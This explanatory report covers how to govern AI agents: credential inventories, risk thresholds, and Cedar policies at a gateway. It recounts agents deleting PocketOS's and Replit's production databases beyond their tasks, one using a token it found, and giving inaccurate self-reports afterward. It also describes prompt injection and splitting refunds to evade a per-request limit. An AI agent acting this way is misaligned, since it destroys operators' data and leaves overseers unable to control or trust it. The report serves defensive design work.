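# Guardrails for AI agents: writing policies, setting risk thresholds by environment, and deciding who sets them

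## What AI agents can change, and what a guardrail is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. If a customer asks about a late parcel, an agent with the right tools can look up the order, change the delivery address and refund the customer, while a chatbot only writes an answer. Companies now connect agents to code, databases, configuration files and payment systems, where a mistake can do more harm than a wrong sentence. A guardrail is any limit on what an agent may do, such as a rule in its instructions, a permission it lacks, an automatic check on each action, or a requirement that a person approve the action.

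Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), counts only AI systems with persistent objectives and the ability to plan over several steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The looser definition is more useful for setting limits, because an agent's tools largely determine what can go wrong.

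OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an early statement of the problem in 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, including restricting the actions an agent can take, requiring approval for serious ones and keeping a way to interrupt it. In one hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and notices, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. According to the paper, GPT-4 could then complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Since then, agents have begun working on live systems, sometimes for hours with nobody watching.

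*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour of human work. Both accounts rest on material from a company that sells agents, and neither describes a typical user. Most stretches of agent work are short. Anthropic found that the median in Claude Code, its coding agent, was about 45 seconds in early 2026, while the longest one in a thousand had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Long runs make guardrails urgent because a person who checks in the next morning is too late to stop anything the agent did overnight.

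### One refund, step by step

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented retailer that sells kitchen equipment online. It takes 8,000 orders a day at an average of $70, or about $390 of sales a minute, and holds records on 1.2 million customers. Its operations agent has four tools, which let it restart a service (one of the programs that make up the shop, such as search or checkout), edit configuration (the settings those programs read), run a database migration (a script that changes the structure or contents of a database) and issue refunds.

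The agent works in three environments, or settings in which its actions take effect. In development, engineers experiment on their own copies of the shop with made-up customers. Staging is a rehearsal copy of the whole shop, with the payment system in test mode. Production is the live shop, with real customers and money.

Say the shop has charged a customer twice for a $140 mixer, and a support employee asks the agent to refund the duplicate. The software around the model sends it the request, the retailer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces text that includes a tool call, a request in a fixed format with the name of the refund tool, the order number and the amount. No money has moved yet. The software passes the tool call to the payment system with a credential, a secret key that identifies the account behind the request and determines what that account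 may do. The payment system checks the key, pays out $140 and returns a confirmation. The software sends the confirmation to the model, which produces either another tool call or a closing message to the employee.

This chain can start without a person. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that stay idle until an event starts them, such as a scheduled task or an automatic message from another program. At three in the morning, the retailer's payment system could alert the agent to the double charge, and the agent would go through the same steps.

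Now suppose the customer also bought a $1,400 oven last week, and the model puts the oven's order number and price into the tool call. The payment system has no record of what the employee asked for. It checks that the key is valid and permits the refund. If the key covers refunds of any size, the customer gets $1,400 and keeps the oven.

### Five places for a limit

The easiest way for the retailer to limit the agent is with an instruction in its prompt that refunds above $100 need a person's confirmation. Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, discusses nearly the same rule in a Help Net Security interview, *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, and objects that a rule which exists only in the prompt is still only an instruction. Nothing between the agent and the refund checks the amount against $100. The model may well follow the rule anyway,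 but the prompt is text, and so are the customer emails and web pages the model reads as it works. Qi and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers hijacked agents that had tools by planting commands in such material, a technique called prompt injection.

A permission limits what the agent's credential allows. If the agent's key covers only refunds up to $100, the payment system rejects the $1,400 call whatever the model has read or concluded. Vorwerck reports that Nuro's engineers set a similar limit by ruling out recursive deletes (commands that erase a folder and everything inside it) in their settings. But a fixed limit also blocks legitimate actions, such as refunding the $140 that the shop really owes. Shavit and colleagues warned that an agent without access to an action might get around the restriction by emailing a person and persuading them to take it.

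An automatic check runs between the tool call and its execution, at a place in the software called the enforcement point. Basu's check lets small refunds go ahead and holds larger ones until a person confirms them. A second model can do the checking instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, which blocks tool calls that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A fixed $100 rule stops the oven refund but lets through a refund of the wrong $90 order. A model that can read the conversation might catch the wrong order as well, but it will sometimes misjudge, and it adds cost to every call.

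An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person to approve an action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode stops the agent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Shavit and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the reviewer needs enough context to understand the action and enough time to think about it. A support lead who sees "refund $1,400, oven" beside a complaint about a mixer would probably notice the mismatch, but might miss it if the prompt showed only an order number and was the fortieth that day. Anthropic's own experiment suggests that people clicking through such prompts miss most of the dangerous ones.

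Recovery limits the damage after an agent has acted. It includes backups, logs of what the agent did and ways to roll a change back. The retailer can find the oven refund in its log and ask the customer to return the money, but the customer may not pay. Shavit and colleagues suggest that actions which people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions which need approval first. That seems right, and it means that anyone who lets refunds through without approval because bad ones can be reversed should already have tried reversing one.

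In practice, organisations combine these limits. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, routes much of its agents' traffic through a relay that inspects requests and keeps permissions narrow, and also runs the automatic classifier. One of its engineers told Vorwerck that he still verifies each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Nobody knows how common such combinations are. In its study of agents in use, Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, though some of the rest may have come from agents with safeguards further downstream that the company could not see.

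### The policy and its enforcement

A policy is the organisation's decision about which actions it allows, under which conditions and on whose authority. Keys, checks and approval screens enforce that decision. For example, "The agent may refund up to $100 without asking; the head of payments decided this in March" is a policy, and the line of code that compares the amount with 100 enforces it.

A company's written policy can easily differ from what its software enforces. The company may have a careful policy that no code carries out, or code that enforces a number nobody chose, such as a software default. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" loosens enforcement without changing the written policy. Separating policy from enforcement also lets a company keep its policy when it changes software. Basu advises companies that change agent frameworks to keep their rules and the possible outcomes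 (allow, confirm, escalate, block) constant and rewrite only the part that intercepts tool calls.

Deciding who has authority over an agent is hard because several parties can place limits on it. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, which trains the model, the system deployer, which builds the software around it and connects the tools, and the user, who sets the task. For the retailer, these are an AI company, its own engineering team and the support employee. In the cheesecake example, the developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have kept the power to buy for themselves, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. Inside an organisation, the nearest equivalent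 is a policy owner, the named person or body with authority to set, change or suspend a rule.

### Terms for weighing an action

The blast radius of an action is everything it could damage if it were wrong, and it depends on the environment at least as much as on the command. A migration that deletes the customer table wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time in development, but in production it deletes 1.2 million records. Restarting the live search service leaves shoppers without search for a minute, while a minute without checkout stops about $390 of sales. An action with a large blast radius can also be quick, as when one real agent deleted a company's production database in nine seconds.

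Reversibility is how completely and how quickly somebody can undo an action. The retailer can restore an old configuration file in a minute. A refund is harder to recover, and an email to a customer can't be recalled. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. The figure is rough because Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session. It also doesn't measure severity, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most emails do no harm.

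A risk threshold is the level of possible harm at which an action must be reviewed, restricted or refused. The retailer's $100 rule is a threshold in dollars. Harm to a database or a reputation has no obvious unit, and some organisations use a severity scale instead. Anthropic graded past Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. An organisation could also use the scale before an agent acts, for example by requiring a person's approval for any action that could reach 7.

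Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic check caught the mismatch. At the retailer, an agent handling refund requests does not need a key that can run migrations, and it should not hold one during that work.

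Separation of duties means that no single person or system controls every step of a sensitive change. In a finance department, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also approve the payment. Similarly, the retailer's agent may write a migration, but another person or system has to approve it for production. The principle also implies that an agent should not be able to change its own limits. If the $100 refund limit is in a configuration file the agent can edit, the agent can raise it, perhaps just to clear a refund that keeps failing.

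The retailer has its agent, four tools and three environments, but it has not yet decided what the agent may change, what limits apply in each environment, or who sets those limits.

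## List what the agent can reach and how much it could damage

The retailer can't decide what its agent may change until somebody has written down what it could change. Most of that depends on credentials, as it did with the oven refund. The work goes in this order:

1. Give the agent its own identity.
2. List every credential it holds or could find.
3. List the operations each credential permits.
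4. For each operation, record the worst single call, who it would hurt, whether anyone can undo it, and where the backups are.

### Identity and credentials

An identity here means an account in the agent's own name, with its own keys. Starting an agent under an engineer's login is quicker, but the agent then inherits all the engineer's permissions. If the retailer's lead engineer can delete databases and change the shop's web address, so can an agent running as her, even though the retailer wanted it only for restarts, settings, migrations and refunds. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions for an outage involving its coding agent, Kiro. A separate account also keeps the agent's actions apart from the engineer's in the logs, and lets the retailer cancel the agent's keys without locking the engineer out.

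Railway, which hosts applications and databases, now lets customers register a login key under a shared workspace, so automated systems no longer have to log in as a member of staff (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). Several systems could still share that key, so this doesn't guarantee each agent its own identity.

The second step is harder because it includes credentials that nobody gave the agent. The retailer's engineers should search everything the agent's account can read, including settings files, command histories, code and old notes. Suppose they find a token for the shop's hosting company that a contractor pasted into a configuration file two years ago. The agent could read the token with its configuration tool and use it in a script run by its migration tool, since scripts on the retailer's servers can send requests over the internet. Neither tool appears to pose this risk by itself.

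Restricting employees' access may leave an agent's access unchanged. Railway customers can limit which projects each employee sees, but according to *Access groups*, a page in Railway's documentation, turning on that restriction does not change what a workspace token can reach, so an agent that uses one keeps the same access.

For the third step, the list should record what each key permits, which may be more than it was created to do. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token that customers can create in its dashboard. An account token covers everything the customer owns, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers a single environment in one project. The page describes no way to limit a token to particular operations, such as reading data but not deleting it. The list should also record each way an operation can be requested, since a system may impose a safety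 delay on a deletion requested through a web page but not on the same deletion requested by a program. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), a commentary for security managers, suggests asking every vendor where on its system the safety checks do not apply.

### What one call could cost

Here is the retailer's list for production. It records what each key allows, so it leaves out the $100 refund rule in the agent's prompt.

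| Operation | Credential | Worst single call | Who it hurts | Can anyone undo it? | Where the backup is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Operations key | Checkout stays down for 20 minutes, at a cost of about $7,800 in sales | Shoppers, the retailer | The service comes back, but the sales may not | Not needed |
| Edit configuration | Operations key | Live checkout runs in test mode for an hour, and 333 orders worth about $23,300 go out unpaid | The retailer | The setting, in a minute; the shipped goods, rarely | Earlier versions in the code repository |
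| Refund an order | Payment key with no upper limit | A refund of the largest order on file, $9,000 | The retailer | Only if the customer pays it back | No backup can help |
| Run a migration | Database key | Deletes 1.2 million customer records | Customers, support staff | Yes, except for changes since last night's copy | In the hosting account, beside the database |
| Read customer records | Database key | Copies 1.2 million names and addresses into a log that outsiders can open | Customers | No | No backup can help |
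| Delete the database's storage | Hosting token in an old configuration file | Removes the database and the nightly copies together | Customers, staff, the retailer | Not by the retailer | In the same hosting account |

The agent has two abilities that nobody meant to give it. It can read every customer record because its database key is broad enough for migrations, and it can delete the database's storage with the contractor's forgotten token.

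The estimates can be rough, because their main use is to rank the operations. Each one covers only a single call, so the list will understate the danger of an action that the agent can repeat quickly. A hundred wrong refunds of $90, for example, cost as much as the $9,000 refund.

Engineers can estimate the damage from losing a database by measuring how long a restore takes and how old the restored copy is. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting a common type of database, advises customers to practise a restore and record both. If the retailer's engineers needed three hours and the shop was closed throughout, it would lose about $70,000 in sales. A nightly copy could be almost 24 hours old, so staff might also have to piece together 8,000 orders, worth $560,000, from payment records and emails. If the copy were three months old, around 720,000 orders would be missing.

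Those figures assume that a copy survives. It may not if the call that destroys the data, or another call with the same key, can also destroy the backup. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes one storage service that keeps backups in a separate vault, so a customer who loses the original volume (the unit of storage that holds the data) can restore from there. The retailer's nightly copies are in the same hosting account as its database, and the contractor's token gives access to that account.

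### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete production data, and that Railway didn't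 warn him when he created it.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, to delete the volume that held the production database. Railway required no confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

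The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment company was still billing them.

Sources disagree about the date, but Crane's account, the best evidence, puts the deletion on Friday 24 April 2026. He writes on a Saturday about "yesterday afternoon" and places the deletion one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), implies Saturday, the day Crane published his post. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and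 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April.

The OECD entry also describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post "30+ hours" is the time from the deletion to when he wrote, with Railway still unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old copy, which was missing three months of records. According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday. Serious disruption therefore lasted longer than 30 hours, though customers were probably without a working database for less time than that.

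Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token covered the whole account, and that the API carried out the deletion at once. Crane is the only source for the other details, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the nine seconds, the purpose of the token and the age of the surviving backup. News reports repeat these details without adding evidence.

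Why the agent deleted the volume is even less certain. When Crane asked, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to be skeptical of such self-reports. A model can write a plausible explanation afterward without any record of what produced the original call.

### What came back and what changed

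Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full". It is less clear which copy Railway used. SecureWorld credits separate disaster backups, which Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite for every customer. But Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which could mean they survived too.

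Other customers shouldn't count on the same rescue. In May 2026, another customer lost about a day of data after a Railway outage, according to the forum thread *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing After Restart*. Railway's support bot replied that the company had no internal snapshots unless the customer had already turned on backups. The bot may have been wrong, but its answer suggests that Railway doesn't keep offsite copies for everyone. A vendor's emergency copy belongs in the backup column only if the vendor has promised it in writing and the customer has tried restoring from it.

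Within a week Railway had changed the API so that a deleted volume remains recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says the company also delayed the deletion of the backups and would review how it presents the different tokens. He recommends that agents connect through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse one of those tools. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

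The 48-hour delay protects a database only when someone deletes its volume. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume, which empties it, deletes all its backups. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes how a customer accidentally replaced a production volume in May. The reply on Railway's forum offered the grace period for a deleted volume but apparently not for a wiped one. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables with a command inside the database asked for the rescue PocketOS got, and was told the two cases were "very different scenarios". All three actions can cause the same data loss, so each needs its own line in the list. The retailer's agent would most likely do its damage through a migration, which runs inside the database, where the delay gives no protection.

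According to Railway's guide to database backups, only offsite exports survive if someone deletes the project or the volume. But in the guide's worked example, the customer creates the storage for those exports inside the same project. Anyone who follows the example should check whether deleting the project would also delete the exports, or use storage outside Railway, which the guide also suggests.

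### Who was at fault

Abdelwahab emphasizes that nobody had asked the agent to take the destructive step. He argues that people distinguish staging from production even when an API treats them alike, but agents often don't. Crane says the agent also broke explicit safety rules, two of which it quoted back to him. One told it never to guess, and the agent admitted breaking it. The other prohibited destructive git commands, which alter a project's version history. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so an agent could have followed that rule and still deleted the volume. The rule against guessing depended on the model detecting that it was guessing.

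Crane directs some of his anger at Cursor. He quotes its documentation on guardrails that can stop tool calls from destroying production environments, and he cites an earlier bug in a mode that was meant to keep the agent from making changes. He doesn't say in his post whether PocketOS had those guardrails switched on or whether a person had to approve the agent's commands, so it is hard to tell whether the product failed or the settings allowed what happened.

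He considers Railway's failures worse because they affected every customer with production data there. Abdelwahab replies that the request carried a valid token and that the API treated it like a request from any automated script. That fairly describes how such interfaces work, but Railway already gave people who made the same request by clicking a button 48 hours to change their minds.

Crane also says customers could not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including one tied to a single environment, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway seems to be correct about environments, and a token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion. But its documentation supports Crane's claim that tokens could not be limited by operation. If he had needed the token for production domains, even the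 narrowest suitable one might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

Other people blamed PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports similar criticism on social media, along with Crane's reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it." But PocketOS did give the agent access, even if unintentionally, by leaving a working token where the agent could read it. Railway's documentation had also already disclosed that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and an earlier customer, tlonny, had asked on the forum how to protect production backups from this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

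Railway's missing delay seems the most serious single failure, since 48 hours would have made all the other mistakes recoverable. PocketOS had no say over that delay, though it could have kept a recent copy of its data somewhere else. The day before the deletion, a proper list would have looked something like this:

| Line in the list | What PocketOS would have written | Weakness it exposes |
|---|---|---|
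| Credentials the agent could find | A Railway token in a file on the developer's machine | The agent can use a key nobody meant it to have |
| Operations the token permits | Anything in the account, including deleting volumes | A key for web domains also controls the database |
| Worst single call | Deletes the production volume, even during a staging task | The token does not separate the two environments |
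| Who it hurts | Rental firms and the people collecting cars | The harm falls on people who never chose to use an agent |
| Can anyone undo it? | Within 48 hours from the dashboard, but not through the API | The route an agent would use has no delay |
| Where the backups are | In the same volume; the next copy is three months old | One call removes the data and every recent copy |

The list would not have shown how Cursor's agent would behave when it encountered a credential mismatch. Filling it in would also have taken some effort, because Crane says the screen gave no warning of how much the token could do. He could have checked by creating an empty volume in a throwaway project and trying to delete it with the token.

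## Write the rules and enforce them outside the model

Suppose the retailer's managers read the list of operations and reply with this policy: "Agents must not make risky changes in production." The policy is too vague to test. One engineer will think that restarting the live search service is risky, and another won't. A $90 refund changes production too. Software can't enforce the policy either, because a tool call contains a tool name and some values but no label marking it as risky.

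The retailer needs rules precise enough that two people looking at the same tool call would give the same answer.

### The parts of a rule

Such a rule has five parts: who is acting, which operation, on what, under which conditions, and with what result. The result can be to allow the action, allow it and log it, ask a person, or refuse. The retailer might start with these:

| Who | Operation | On what | Condition | Result |
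|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations agent | Edit configuration | Development copy | None | Allow |
| Operations agent | Run a migration | Staging database | None | Allow and log |
| Operations agent | Refund an order | Live payment system | $100 or less | Allow and log |
| Operations agent | Refund an order | Live payment system | More than $100 | Ask |
| Operations agent | Run a migration | Live database | None | Refuse |
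| Anyone | Anything not listed | Anywhere | None | Refuse |

The last row is refusal by default, so the agent can't perform an operation the engineers forgot to list. If the agent needs that operation, somebody complains and the engineers find out. If the default were to allow, they would discover an operation they had forgotten to block only after it caused damage.

The rules should come from the list of what the agent can reach. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework that starts from a similar document, a register linking each of an agent's capabilities to what could go wrong. Each risk gets a rule that governs tool calls, and the most serious actions go to a person who can approve, modify or deny them. In the paper's example, a hospital agent can read patient records but not alter them, and a clinician must approve any change it recommends to a treatment plan.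 The framework also keeps every version of the rules, so an investigator can see which version applied at the time of an accident. The paper describes a plan to test the framework with 50 to 100 scenarios per agent but reports no results.

Some rules should hold without exception, and others should only raise a warning. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which block any action that breaks them or send it to a person, from soft rules, which produce a risk signal to weigh with other information. Its hard rules cover payments above a threshold and commands that rewrite a project's version history, while a soft rule covers trading in volatile stocks. The retailer's $100 limit would be a hard rule, but a third refund to the same customer in a month might only deserve a flag.

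The framework's three pillars are transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. The software records what the agent does, ties each decision to a person or system, and gives the agent more freedom only as it proves reliable. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a customer-service email agent. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the framework in production or compared it with alternatives.

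Their examples also show how easily a rule can change when it is written as code. Their table of rules bars the agent from reading credential files at all, while the matching rule in the sample code allows it with a person's approval. Either rule could be sensible, but a manager who had read only the table would not expect that anyone could approve such a read.

### Two rules in Cedar

Cedar is a language for writing access rules, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) say it is meant to keep those rules out of an application's code. Developers write the rules as separate policies, and an engine evaluates each request against them. The retailer could then change its refund limit without modifying the agent, and an auditor could read all the rules in one place. AWS now applies Cedar to agents' tool calls in a service announced in *Policy in Amazon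 Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

A Cedar rule starts with its effect, either permit or forbid. Then come the principal (who), the action (which operation) and the resource (on what), followed by any conditions. In plain words, the retailer's refund rule is: "The operations agent may refund up to $100 on the live shop." In Cedar it looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
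  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<production-gateway-arn>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "operations-agent" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 10000
};
```

The refund tool takes amounts in cents, so 10000 means $100. The lower limit blocks negative amounts such as minus $50, which are also less than $100. The resource is the gateway, the program that all the agent's live tool calls pass through. The retailer would replace the text in angle brackets with the gateway's address.

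The migration rule allows only the release system to run migrations on the live database. The release system runs only scripts that an engineer has approved.

```
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTarget___run_migration",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<production-gateway-arn>"
)
unless {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "release-system"
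};
```

This rule only exempts the release system from the ban. The retailer still has to write a permit rule before the system can do anything.

The ban protects against later mistakes in the permit rules. Cedar's documentation states that the engine already refuses any request that no permit rule matches, but in six months a hurried engineer might add a rule permitting agents to use every database tool. The agent still couldn't run a migration on the live database, because in Cedar a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, regardless of their order. AWS reports that it has proved these properties of Cedar with automated reasoning, a way of checking software mathematically. The proof covers how the engine combines rules, not whether $100 is a sensible limit.

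According to Cedar's description of its authorization process, the engine skips any rule that produces an error. If it skips a permit rule, the agent loses a permission, but if it skips a forbid rule, the protection disappears and another rule may allow the action. The migration rule therefore checks that a username exists before reading it.

If the retailer retires its agent and later reuses the name "operations-agent" for a new one, the new agent inherits the old one's permissions. Cedar's documentation recommends unique identifiers that nobody reuses, with the readable name in a comment. The examples here use readable names only for brevity.

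AWS's own examples contain small mistakes that testing should catch. *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its code permits only amounts below $500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The same example puts two underscores in the middle of the action name, whereas AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* specifies three. Somebody would soon notice a misspelled action in a permit rule, because the rule would give no permission, but the same mistake in a forbid rule might go unnoticed until an agent did what the rule was supposed to prevent.

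Software can find some of these mistakes. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a checker that compares each rule with the list of real tools and then looks for logical errors. In one example, a rule permits refunds only to customers who are both gold and platinum members, which is impossible. In another, one rule permits gold customers refunds below $100, but a second forbids them any refund below $500, so they get none. AWS also uses a language model to translate plain English into Cedar, and the checker to correct the translations. It claims this makes them significantly more accurate but gives no figures. A checker can't detect that somebody typed $1,000 when the managers meant $100. The retailer should therefore keep a set of test calls for each rule, such as refunds of $99.99, $100 and $100.01, and run them after every change.

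### Two calls through the enforcement point

AWS argues that the rules have to sit outside the model because the model's plan can't be trusted. Prompt injection can change the plan, and the model can also come up with a harmful action on its own. Checks inside each tool are harder to get around than rules in a prompt, but checks spread across dozens of tools are hard to review, so AWS puts the rules in the gateway instead.

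Say a $60 kettle arrives broken and a support employee asks the agent for a refund. The model produces a tool call with the name of the refund tool, the order number and an amount of 6000. The retailer's software sends the call to the gateway with the agent's access token. The gateway takes the agent's name from the token and the amount from the call, and passes both to the policy engine. The refund rule matches and no forbid rule does, so the engine allows the call. The gateway contacts the payment system only after the engine allows the call, using a payment key that the agent never sees. The confirmation returns by the same route, and the gateway logs the call.

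Now the model confuses the mixer with the oven again and requests a refund of 140000 cents. The amount is over the limit, so the refund rule doesn't match. No other rule permits the call, so the engine refuses it and the payment system receives nothing. The model gets back an error, which it can pass on to the employee. In an example from AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the error contains the explanation "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)."

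The retailer's table lists "ask" as the result for a refund above $100, but Cedar can only allow or deny. Cedar therefore denies the refund, and the retailer's software has to recognize that denial and send the request to a person.

The agent's name comes from the token, which the model can't alter. The model chooses the refund amount, but checking it still works because the payment system will pay exactly the amount that the engine checked. If the migration tool had a field called "approved", a rule that relied on it would be useless because the model could fill in "true".

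A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found to contact Railway directly, so a gateway in front of its official tools would never have received that request. The retailer therefore has to remove stray credentials and block other routes to its live systems. Even for requests that go through its gateway, AWS applies its policies only to tools. Agents connect to the gateway through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools and data, which treats tools separately from "resources", such as documents the agent can read. If the retailer published customer records as resources, the agent could read them without a policy check.

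The retailer must also decide what happens when the policy engine fails. Refusing every action would delay refunds for a while, but allowing every action would leave the agent without limits.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding tools. As Fortune reported, he had already declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system should change.

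When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without authorization, panicked when its queries came back empty, and ignored instructions to wait for human approval. It also said he couldn't roll the database back, which was wrong, because he recovered the data himself. The agent's account of its own panic deserves no more trust than that claim. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

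The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since Fortune describes no permission or check behind it and the deletion went through. An instruction like that probably makes a model leave production alone more often, but Lemkin's agent still had working access to the live database, and nothing stopped its destructive command from running.

Masad's main fix was to separate development databases from production ones automatically. An agent working in development then cannot reach the live data, however it interprets its instructions. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

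With Cedar, the retailer could enforce a freeze by adding one forbid rule covering every tool that can change the live shop. Forbid overrides permit, so nobody would need to edit the other rules, and deleting the forbid rule would end the freeze.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so the model can get around the refund rule by splitting a refund. The shop owes the customer $140 for the mixer. If the gateway refuses that refund, the model might try two refunds of $70, and both would go through. The customer would get the right amount in this case, but the same method would pay out the $1,400 oven in 14 refunds of $100.

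*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many of the violations organisations fear most are of this kind. It gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. The agent may need to do both in its ordinary work, and each can be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. Removing either permission would prevent the leak but also block the legitimate work.

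The paper's subtitle is *Policies on Paths*, a path being the series of steps an agent takes on a task. It defines a policy as a function:

```
π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

A is the agent, including recorded details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each completed step, and s is the step the agent proposes next. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential data. The function returns the probability that step s would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same probability and an auditor can reproduce any decision.

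Under this definition, an ordinary list of permissions is a very simple policy. It returns 0 if the agent may use that type of action and 1 if it may not, ignoring the path. The retailer's Cedar rule also checks the amount, but still not the path. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy, because it changes what the agent is likely to propose without evaluating the proposal.

The paper's rule against leaks gives a score above 0 only when the next step would send data outside. The score is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has touched so far, divided by the top of the scale. Suppose the retailer grades its data from 0 to 5, with product prices at 1 and customers' addresses at 4. Reading the addresses scores 0, because it sends nothing outside. An email to a supplier scores 0.2 if the agent has read only prices, and 0.8 if it has also read addresses. The organisation decides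 which scores let the step pass, which pause it for a hint or a person's approval, and which end the task.

When several policies apply, the engine multiplies the probabilities that each one is not violated and subtracts the result from 1 to get a combined violation probability. Two policies with violation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.44. Ten policies at 0.1 each give about 0.65, so the engine can block an action for many small risks when no single policy would have blocked it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also assumes that violations are independent, but violations of two rules about the same email usually aren't.

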